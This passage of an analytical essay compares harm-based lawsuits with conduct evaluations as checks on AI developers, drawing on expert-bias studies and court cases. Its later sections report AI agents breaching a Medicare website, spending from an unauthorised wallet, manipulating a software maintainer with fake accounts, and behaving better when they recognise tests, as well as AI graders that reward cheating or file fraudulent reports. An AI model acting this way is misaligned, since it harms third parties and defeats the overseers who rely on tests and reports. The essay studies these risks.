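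On the Psychopathy Checklist, one of the two tests, the prosecution's experts gave average scores about three points higher than the defence's in all three main cases. The researchers then paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large, in that direction, less than 3% of the time.

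The gap was smaller on the other test, the Static-99, which leaves less to the expert's judgment, as Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* points out. If the same is true of damages, an expert's loyalty should have little effect on their estimate of a laptop's price, but a large effect on their forecast of a career or their opinion about what caused a kidney failure.

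Experts in real trials also tend to favour the side that called them, but *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that trial records cannot show why, because lawyers may choose experts who already agree with them. In the experiment, the researchers assigned the experts to sides, so the experts' belief about who was paying them, together with a short talk, was enough to change their scores. A real litigant can also look for a sympathetic expert.

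Not every expert in the study was biased, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. Those who were may not have known it. When the researchers later showed participants how their scores compared, the participants tended to think other kinds of expert were the ones vulnerable to bias. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. Cross-examination is unlikely to expose a bias that the witness sincerely denies.

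A more recent experiment found a weaker effect. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people in Germany who knew how to assess witnesses, more than half of them students, to review a summary of a child abuse case. Participants believed they were working for the defence, for lawyers on the prosecution's side or for the court. The groups' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly, but the defence group put more weight on evidence against the child's statement than the prosecution group. Using a structured method to compare rival explanations did not significantly change this difference.

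These experts were judging an offender's risk or a witness's credibility, so applying the results to assessors of harm is an inference. The results apply at least as well to evaluators of conduct. A safety auditor whom an AI company selects and pays is in much the same position as the prosecution's psychologists, but faces no opposing expert who might be biased the other way. In court, two opposite biases could cancel out if the fact-finder gave both experts equal weight. Earlier work by Murrie and Boccaccini suggests that fact-finders don't always do this, since jurors in sexual predator cases were more doubtful of defence experts than of the state's.

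The researchers could measure the bias only because they gave many experts the same file and told them different things about who was paying. In a real trial, nobody learns what an expert would have said if the other side had hired them.

### Ten thousand diagnoses of silicosis

Breathing silica dust can cause silicosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to RAND's *Diagnostic Abuse in Silica Litigation* (2009), a growing number of American workers were claiming compensation for lung damage from silica by 2001, and in 2003 more than 10,000 of these claims came before one federal judge in Texas, Janis Graham Jack. The claimants' lawyers had hired the doctors who made the diagnoses.

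In June 2005 the judge ruled the doctors' opinions inadmissible because they had not followed the standard methods of clinical practice. The judge wrote that the doctors seemed to believe "they were practicing law rather than medicine" (quoted in a legal trade journal, BNA 2005). The judge also called the diagnoses behind all but one of the 10,000 cases "fatally unreliable" and the claims "manufactured for money", according to Behrens and Schaecher (2010) in *RAND Institute for Civil Justice Report*.

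An unreliable diagnosis does not prove that a worker was healthy. Some of the claimants may have had silicosis, and the ruling left them without the evidence they needed. But the diagnoses were poor evidence of who was ill, even though whether someone is injured should be among the easier things for a court to find.

In malpractice files, claimants rarely seemed to have invented harm, but those claims usually began with a patient who felt badly treated. In the silica litigation, lawyers organised mass screening programmes to find claimants, and the article in BNA's journal links the same group of lawyers to screenings for asbestos and diet drug claims. The low rate of invented harm in malpractice cases is a poor guide to cases where someone is paid to produce diagnoses in bulk.

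The defendants exposed the problem by investigating it and presenting their evidence at a three-day hearing in February 2005, as Inman (2005) reported in *Judge's Order Shows Contempt for Doctors' and Lawyers' Tactics*. Bringing the claims together probably helped. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Order No. 29* covered 111 cases, which gave the defendants a strong reason to pay for a thorough investigation and let one judge see thousands of diagnoses at once. A company facing a single doubtful claim might have settled because checking the diagnosis would have cost more.

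### A ghostwritten report in Ecuador

If experts favour whoever hires them, a court could appoint its own. *A scientist's take on scientific evidence in the courtroom* describes impartial scientific panels and a duty owed to the court as promising for this reason, but states that courts cannot currently afford them. A party may also influence the neutral expert, as a lawsuit in Ecuador shows.

Residents of the Ecuadorian Amazon sued the oil company Chevron over pollution from decades of drilling, and the court appointed an engineer, Richard Cabrera, to assess the damage. Chevron later sued the residents' American lawyer, Steven Donziger, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The judge in *Chevron Corp. v. Donziger* (2014) found that the residents' team had paid Cabrera so that he would "totally play ball". The team's consultants, Stratus, had secretly written most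 of his report and then criticised it in public to make Cabrera look independent.

That last step undermined a sensible way of checking a report. People normally trust a neutral expert more when the side that benefits from the report also criticizes it, so the false criticism made the report seem more credible than silence would have.

The Ecuadorian court ordered Chevron to pay $8.646 billion. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the finding that bribery, coercion and fraud had produced the judgment, according to ELR's *Chevron Corp. v. Donziger* (2016). The appeals court also upheld an order barring Donziger and two of the residents from enforcing the judgment in the United States.

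Donziger's side rejects these findings. YubaNet's *Report Details How U.S. Courts Endorsed Chevron's Fabricated Evidence* presents that side's argument that they rest mainly on a corrupt witness whom Chevron paid $2 million to testify falsely about a bribe to the Ecuadorian trial judge. If so, Chevron influenced the American court just as it accused its opponents of influencing the Ecuadorian one. The objection mainly addresses the bribery finding and responds less to the evidence about Cabrera's report, though Donziger's side disputes that finding too.

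Some of the evidence came from a documentary maker whom the residents' team had allowed to record its work. American courts ordered the film-maker to give Chevron unused footage. In one recording, Donziger told colleagues that "facts do not exist, facts are created". Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016), a lawyer's commentary on the appeal, offers a less sinister reading of the remark, close to Jerome Frank's view of trials. Within limits, a court's findings are conclusive even if mistaken. The commentary suggests that this may explain much of the appeal's outcome. The same rule would make it hard to correct the American findings if the paid witness had lied.

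Few defendants could have afforded Chevron's investigation. The New York case also concerned how Donziger's team obtained the judgment and did not establish how much damage the drilling had done. After long proceedings in two countries, the two sides still did not agree on a figure for the harm.

### The missing crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A defendant sometimes holds the best record of an accident, as the carmaker Tesla did in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. While reaching for a dropped phone, he drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

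The car compiled a "snapshot" of what its cameras and sensors had detected and sent it to Tesla within moments. Angulo and the Benavides family began asking Tesla for crash data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla maintained that it had never received the complete snapshot, although the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

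The claimants were preparing to go to trial without the snapshot when, in August 2024, they obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them since the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker who had spent years taking Tesla computers apart found the snapshot within minutes in a copy of the computer's contents. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla had earlier suggested switching the computer on to see what it held, but the hacker opposed this because it could have destroyed the data.

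The claimants accused Tesla of deliberately hiding and trying to destroy evidence. Judge Beth Bloom was not persuaded that it had, but found that it had negligently failed to locate the data in time. She refused to rule for the claimants or treat the car as defective without a trial, but ordered Tesla to pay the costs of recovering and testing the data. Bolado (2025) reported in *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial* that jurors at the trial watched testimony in which a Tesla engineer could not explain how someone had permanently deleted or moved the data.

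Both sides then used the recovered data. A video made from the snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers 170 feet in under two seconds. The claimants argued that Autopilot should have warned McGee that the road was ending, while Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The snapshot was good evidence of what the car had detected, but the jury still had to decide how much Tesla was to blame.

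In August 2025 the jury put Tesla's share at 33%. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla claims the dispute about the data then distorted the verdict against it. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified only about this dispute, and that the claimants' lawyers had argued a cover-up showed Tesla knew its car was defective. It pointed out that the judge had found no cover-up and had ruled the handling of the data irrelevant to punitive damages. One of the claimants' experts had told the press that the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

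The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. While the appeal was pending that summer, business groups supported Tesla in a brief listed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three state attorneys general also asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

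If Tesla is right about the jury, the missing data could have distorted the payment in either direction. Without the snapshot, the claimants might have lost or received less. Once they found it, the story of its disappearance may have increased the award. Neither effect is related to how badly the crash hurt anyone. The parties mainly disputed cause and blame rather than the severity of the harm.

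The claimants succeeded partly because the police had kept a physical copy of the evidence outside Tesla's control. In the hospital case, the agent's logs might exist only on the supplier's servers, so there would be no physical copy to recover. The evidence in cars may also be getting harder to obtain. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

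### When exposure is enough to deter

Exposure protects a harm-based sanction only if it makes influence cost more than the precaution. Suppose the developer in the $100 million example buys influence, and a court that discovers this awards the full $100 million but adds no penalty. If the chance of discovery is d, the developer's expected cost is $7 million plus d times $4 million. The precaution alone would cost $9 million, so influence is cheaper unless the court would discover it at least half the time. If the court also imposed a $100 million penalty on discovery, a 14% chance would be enough.

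Judge Bloom's order shows why such penalties can be hard to impose. American courts usually reserve the most severe sanctions for parties that disobey an order wilfully or in bad faith, not for those that search carelessly. This protects parties that make honest mistakes, but it also means a company risks little by searching badly for records that might hurt its case. The European product directive is stricter in one respect, since disobeying a disclosure order is enough for the court to presume a defect.

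Judges do sometimes find bad faith. In another lawsuit over a death involving a Tesla, the company's lawyers said they had found no reports of incidents during testing. Electrek reported that the judge called this "not credible" and said it appeared to be a wilful or intentional misrepresentation.

Exposed cases are evidence that courts can correct themselves, especially when an opponent has the money to investigate and the power to demand documents. But they cannot show how often litigants' attempts at influence succeed, because a successful attempt ends in what looks like an ordinary verdict or in no verdict at all. Benavides Leon's sister and Angulo said Tesla had offered them a confidential settlement and that they gave up a lot of money by refusing it. If they had settled, as most claimants do, the public might never have learned that Tesla had the data.

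## What capable AI systems change

A company facing a harm-based sanction can lower its payments by causing less harm, keeping people from noticing the harm it causes, or influencing what a court finds about the harm they do notice. Only the first helps potential victims. AI could make all three easier, and it could also make it easier to satisfy an evaluator of conduct.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the goals people actually have. For example, reducing reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime, and persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them work out what is true. Trial and error works well on easily measured goals because every attempt gets a score, and machine learning makes it possible to try far more strategies. Christiano feared that law enforcement guided by such measures would eventually suppress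 complaints and hide its own failures.

Police forces can do some of this without AI. Eckhouse, who studied how police respond to statistical targets, notes that a department can reclassify a reported rape as "unfounded", meaning that it has concluded the crime did not occur. This removes the rape from the statistics, just as preventing it would have. Other crimes never reach the police. According to the Presley Center (2026), the rate of rape and sexual assault in American police statistics fell from 0.45 to 0.40 per 1,000 people between 2022 and 2023, while the rate in a national survey of victims rose from 0.40 to 0.78. The comparison is shaky, because a survey that picks up unreported crimes should not have found a lower rate than the police did in 2022. Still, the two measures moved in opposite directions, and anyone paid to lower the police figure would have looked successful.

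Hiding harm and shaping findings reinforce each other. If the developer with a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm can hide the harm 40% of the time, and can cut any award by 40% when the harm comes out, it expects to pay $3.6 million instead of $10 million. The $4 million precaution that would halve the risk now saves it only $1.8 million.

### Harm that nobody notices

On 19 June 2026, between about 4 and 5 a.m., an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and nobody had asked it to hack anything. In September, the government announced that the agent had accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

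Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email.

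The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that patient records or personal information had been accessed, or that data had been deleted. But both the news of the breach and the first account of its harm came from OpenAI, which had caused the breach and would be the defendant in a lawsuit.

The breach was hard to find even without the agent covering its tracks. OpenAI found it in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", far more than any team of people could read. An agent can also affect people who don't know it exists. The owner of a crushed laptop knows there has been an accident, but a stranger may not notice that an agent has sent one extra request to their server.

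Other incidents resembled the Medicare breach in this respect. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's page for such disclosures. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it. In its written reasoning, the model treated the money as "effectively abandoned". If the money was abandoned, its owner was unlikely to notice the loss and sue.

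An evaluator with access to OpenAI's logs could in principle have found all of these incidents without waiting for a victim, so for harm of this kind, AI weakens the court's position more than the evaluator's. But OpenAI owns the logs, and it chose to search them and publish what it found. A developer that had to pay for every incident it uncovered would have a reason to search less thoroughly.

### Fake witnesses in California

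People have already used AI to try to change what a court believes. In *Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield* (2025), claimants without a lawyer sued a property company in California and submitted video testimony from witnesses when they asked the court to rule in their favour without a trial. According to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*, Judge Victoria Kolakowski found two of the videos to be fake. The woman in them spoke in a monotone and did not pause where a person would, and her mouth did not match her words.

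The judge compared the suspect videos with an apparently genuine one of the same witness, in a part of the order quoted by EDRM, an organisation that works on electronic evidence. The suspect videos had looping footage and little facial expression. One claimant tried to shift the blame to the witness. But the file's data listed an iPhone 6 Plus as the recording device. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake videos and images lead to terminating sanctions* (2025) quotes the judge's observation that Apple's AI features need a much newer phone.

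The judge dismissed the lawsuit. PilieroMazza's *Artificial intelligence or artificial interference* explains that she considered a fine too light and a referral for criminal prosecution too severe.

The court caught this forgery because it was crude. A claimant with better software and a little more care over the file data would have left fewer clues, and video tools have improved since. Crowell & Moring's *Navigating deepfakes in litigation, arbitration and mediation* warns that fact-finders who know about forgeries may also dismiss genuine recordings. A defendant can benefit from this without forging anything, just by having its lawyers remind the jury how easy forgery has become.

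AI forgery does the most damage to findings that already depended most on testimony. A convincing forged recording could change what a jury believes about how much pain a woman is in, or about whether her doctor would have looked at her record. It can't make a healthy woman's blood tests show kidney failure, and if anyone doubts an old result, a doctor can take new blood.

### A victim statement from a dead man

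AI-made material can influence a court even when everyone knows AI made it. In 2021 a driver in Arizona shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI likeness of him forgave the killer in words written by Pelkey's sister. The judge praised the video and imposed ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than prosecutors had requested.

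The video probably does not explain the extra year, since it expressed forgiveness and the family had asked for a long sentence in their own statements. It also came after the conviction, so it played no part in deciding whether anyone had harmed Pelkey. The closest equivalent in a civil case is an award for grief or suffering, where no invoice limits the amount and a moving presentation might well raise it.

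### An expert's prompts

In January 2020 an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston killed three people and damaged many homes. Victims sued 3M, among others, claiming that it had failed to service the factory's gas detection system properly. 3M hired an engineer named Autenrieth to write an independent report. His fee was $90,000 for 30 pages, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026).

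A lawyer for the victims noticed a document that looked machine-written. The two sides paused Autenrieth's pre-trial questioning for three hours while he collected 350 pages of his ChatGPT logs. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the logs included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". In another exchange, he uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reported in September that the victims' lawyers attributed more than 80% of the report to ChatGPT.

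3M tried to disqualify its own expert. The victims called him to the stand, where he admitted that ChatGPT had produced most of the report but stood by his credentials, according to Irish Legal News' *US*. The jury found 3M 30% responsible. Arnold & Itkin's *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), an announcement by the victims' law firm, says the award went to 24 survivors.

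Juries have disagreed about whether 3M was responsible for the explosion, so the verdict against it does not show that the prompts decided the case. 3M plans to appeal two more verdicts that found it partly responsible, but in May 2026 a Houston jury found that it was not responsible at all (Martínez, 2026, *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion*). The claimants in the Houston trial were business and property owners, so the juries did not hear identical cases, but they all had to decide whether 3M shared responsibility for the same explosion.

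The case also shows that AI can make influence easier to detect. The forensic psychologists who scored offenders in favour of whichever side had hired them left no record of why they did so. Autenrieth's instructions were recorded word for word in logs that the other side could demand. Influence may not stay this easy to detect, because experts who read about the case will learn to phrase their prompts more neutrally, and a company that runs its own model may keep no logs.

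### Evidence that nobody asked for

These three cases all involve people using AI for their own purposes, but a New Mexico case is harder to classify. A defence lawyer appealing a client's murder conviction filed a brief containing police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had invented, according to KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT*. The News International's *ChatGPT made up police testimony in New Mexico murder appeal* (2026) reports that the lawyer said he had used ChatGPT to summarise the trial. The state's supreme court held him in contempt.

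If his account is true, nobody intended to deceive the court, but the false testimony could still mislead a judge who did not check it against the transcript. A first trial, unlike an appeal, often has no comparable record to check, so an invented detail in a summary of someone's medical history might go unnoticed.

### What American evidence rules cover

American judges mostly handle AI material under general rules written before it existed. According to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY allows expert's use of ChatGPT to confirm alternative design*, the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence had identified two questions by November 2024: whether deepfakes require new rules on authenticity, and whether courts need a new power over machine-learning output that no expert witness presents.

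The judiciary published a draft rule on the second question, Rule 707, in August 2025 and took public comments until February 2026. The rule would hold machine output to the same standard of reliability as a human expert's opinion. On the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027. The committee also worked on a rule for deepfakes but decided to keep it in reserve. A federal judge judging videos like those in *Mendones* would therefore have to rely on the ordinary requirement that a party show its evidence is what the party says it is.

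Rule 707 would not have applied to 3M's report either, because a human expert presented it. For such experts, the issue is how much of the opinion is their own. In the New York ruling that Winston & Strawn discuss, the court allowed testimony from an expert who had used ChatGPT to confirm an alternative design for a product. That is far less than having it write most of the report. Many experts' use will fall between the two, and a court can tell where only if it sees the prompts.

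### How persuasive AI has become

Besides forging evidence, an AI system might shape a court's finding by arguing better than a lawyer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults in which 19 AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

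That is Christiano's contrast between persuading people and helping them find the truth, measured on a large scale. However, the participants had no opposing lawyer to correct the false claims and nothing to lose by being wrong.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) describes an earlier experiment that did include an opponent. In short online debates, 900 people each faced either another person or GPT-4, which is now a very old model. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater 64% of the time, leaving out ties. Without those details, it did about as well as a human. American lawyers learn a little about jurors during jury selection, but they have to address all of them at once, so they cannot tailor an argument to each one in private.

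Companies could use AI to rehearse trials. A developer sees too few real verdicts to learn much from them. Christiano describes a way around this, which is to build a good predictive model of a person and then search for whatever will influence that person. A litigant could test thousands of versions of an argument on simulated jurors before the trial begins. Lawyers already pay for mock juries, but a simulated jury costs almost nothing. How much this helps depends on how closely the simulated jurors resemble real ones.

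### When a model recognises a test

Judgments of conduct have a weakness that findings of harm do not. Evaluators usually test an AI system before its release, and the system may recognise the test and change its behaviour as a result. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls this evaluation awareness.

The issue became prominent after an incident during the institute's own testing in July 2026. AISI had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had internet access and that its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and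 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

The model invented supporters to change the maintainer's decision, though nobody had told it to, much as a litigant might invent witnesses to sway a court.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted from the incident. A sanction based only on harm would therefore have been zero, although any competent evaluator would have failed the model.

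When the institute replayed the scenario in simulation, newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

An invented example shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of the sessions it takes to be real and 0.1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will measure a violation rate of 0.48%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises 95% of tests, they will measure about 0.2%. The successor seems more than twice as safe, but both models will break the rule in 2% of customers' sessions.

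A court that hears from those customers does not have this problem. A model that recognises a test can score better for conduct, but any database it has deleted in use is still gone. This is the strongest reason to think that AI weakens judgments of conduct more than findings of harm, at least when the conduct comes from a staged test and the victim will notice the harm.

But awareness of a test does not always improve a model's score. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked when, if asked directly, it answered that the attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and recommended that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's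 reasoning mentions a simulation.

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by making them more realistic. AISI built one that imitates the work of a coding agent inside an AI company. Evaluators can also sample logs from ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise. A model that treated every session as a possible test might behave well in all of them, which would be fine for its customers.

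Someone still has to read the sampled logs, and with so many sessions the reader is often another AI. OpenAI's disclosures include two failures by AI graders. In one, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI grader scoring its work did not consistently treat this as a problem, and marked some of the responses correct. In the other, on 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that a scoring program that misses cheating rewards it, which makes cheating more likely next time. This is an example of Yudkowsky's point 18 in a real training system. AISI reported in December 2026 that the most capable models are becoming harder to monitor.

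### When both sides have AI

Claimants can use AI too. If AI made both sides' arguments five times as effective, the ratio between their efforts would stay the same, and so would the claimant's chance of winning under Hirshleifer and Osborne's formula.

AI could even help the weaker side. Under that formula, a claimant with a strong case who is outspent ten to one wins only 29% of the time. Suppose AI gives each side extra help equal to what the richer side was already spending. The claimant's effort rises from 1 to 11 and the defendant's from 10 to 20, which raises the claimant's chance of winning to 69%. A cheap AI service that can read a thousand pages of medical records may help someone who could not have afforded an expert far more than it helps a company with a large legal department.

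An AI system that explained hospital files to patients could help them recognise injuries that now go unclaimed, and could make small cases cheap enough for lawyers to take. It would also make unfounded claims easier to produce in bulk, as mass screenings did with silicosis.

The assumption of equal gains is doubtful when the defendant is an AI developer. The agent that broke into the Medicare site was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. A developer can use such models in its own defence, while the claimant is limited to models on sale, possibly from the same developer. The developer also holds the logs and understands its system better than any outside expert. A court order to disclose the logs would reduce the developer's advantage more than giving the claimant a better model would.

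Evaluators of conduct also gain from AI, and a safety reviewer at a well-funded institute is better placed to use it than an injured patient. But claimants have a more direct reason to use it, since they keep the damages if they win.

### Injury suits against AI developers

Juries have heard few of these arguments. The best-known early case was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a Florida mother brought after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to go ahead, including those that treated the chatbot as a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

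Newer suits raise the same difficulty. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* describes a suit accusing OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and failing to protect its users. If it goes to trial, the court will have to work out what the man would have done without the advice. Such a claimant has one advantage over the hospital's patient, because a conversation with a chatbot leaves a written record and the user usually has a copy.

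*Benavides v. Tesla* reached a verdict and is the closest of these cases to a test of the three routes. The jury heard evidence about a driver-assistance system and about data that Tesla had failed to produce. But it was people who lost track of that data and argued about it, so the case doesn't show how a court would cope if the product itself had deleted the logs or written a misleading account of the crash.

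### Harm too large for a court

A harm-based sanction requires a working court. A cyberattack that wiped out a country's court records, or a disaster that brought down its government, might never lead to a finding. The worst harms would then carry no sanction. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses to address this problem.

Weil's scheme depends on frequent near misses, but Christiano notes that if people do well at stopping small AI failures early, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". If developers fix every minor failure as it appears, courts will see few of them, and the remaining risk will come from failures that nobody has learned to catch.

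Christiano also thinks that systems seeking influence would mostly try to be useful and look harmless until it was too late to stop them. Until then, such a system would cause no harm for a court to find, and it would also pass its safety tests. An evaluator could at least examine, before the disaster, how it works inside or what it does when it has no reason to think anyone is watching.
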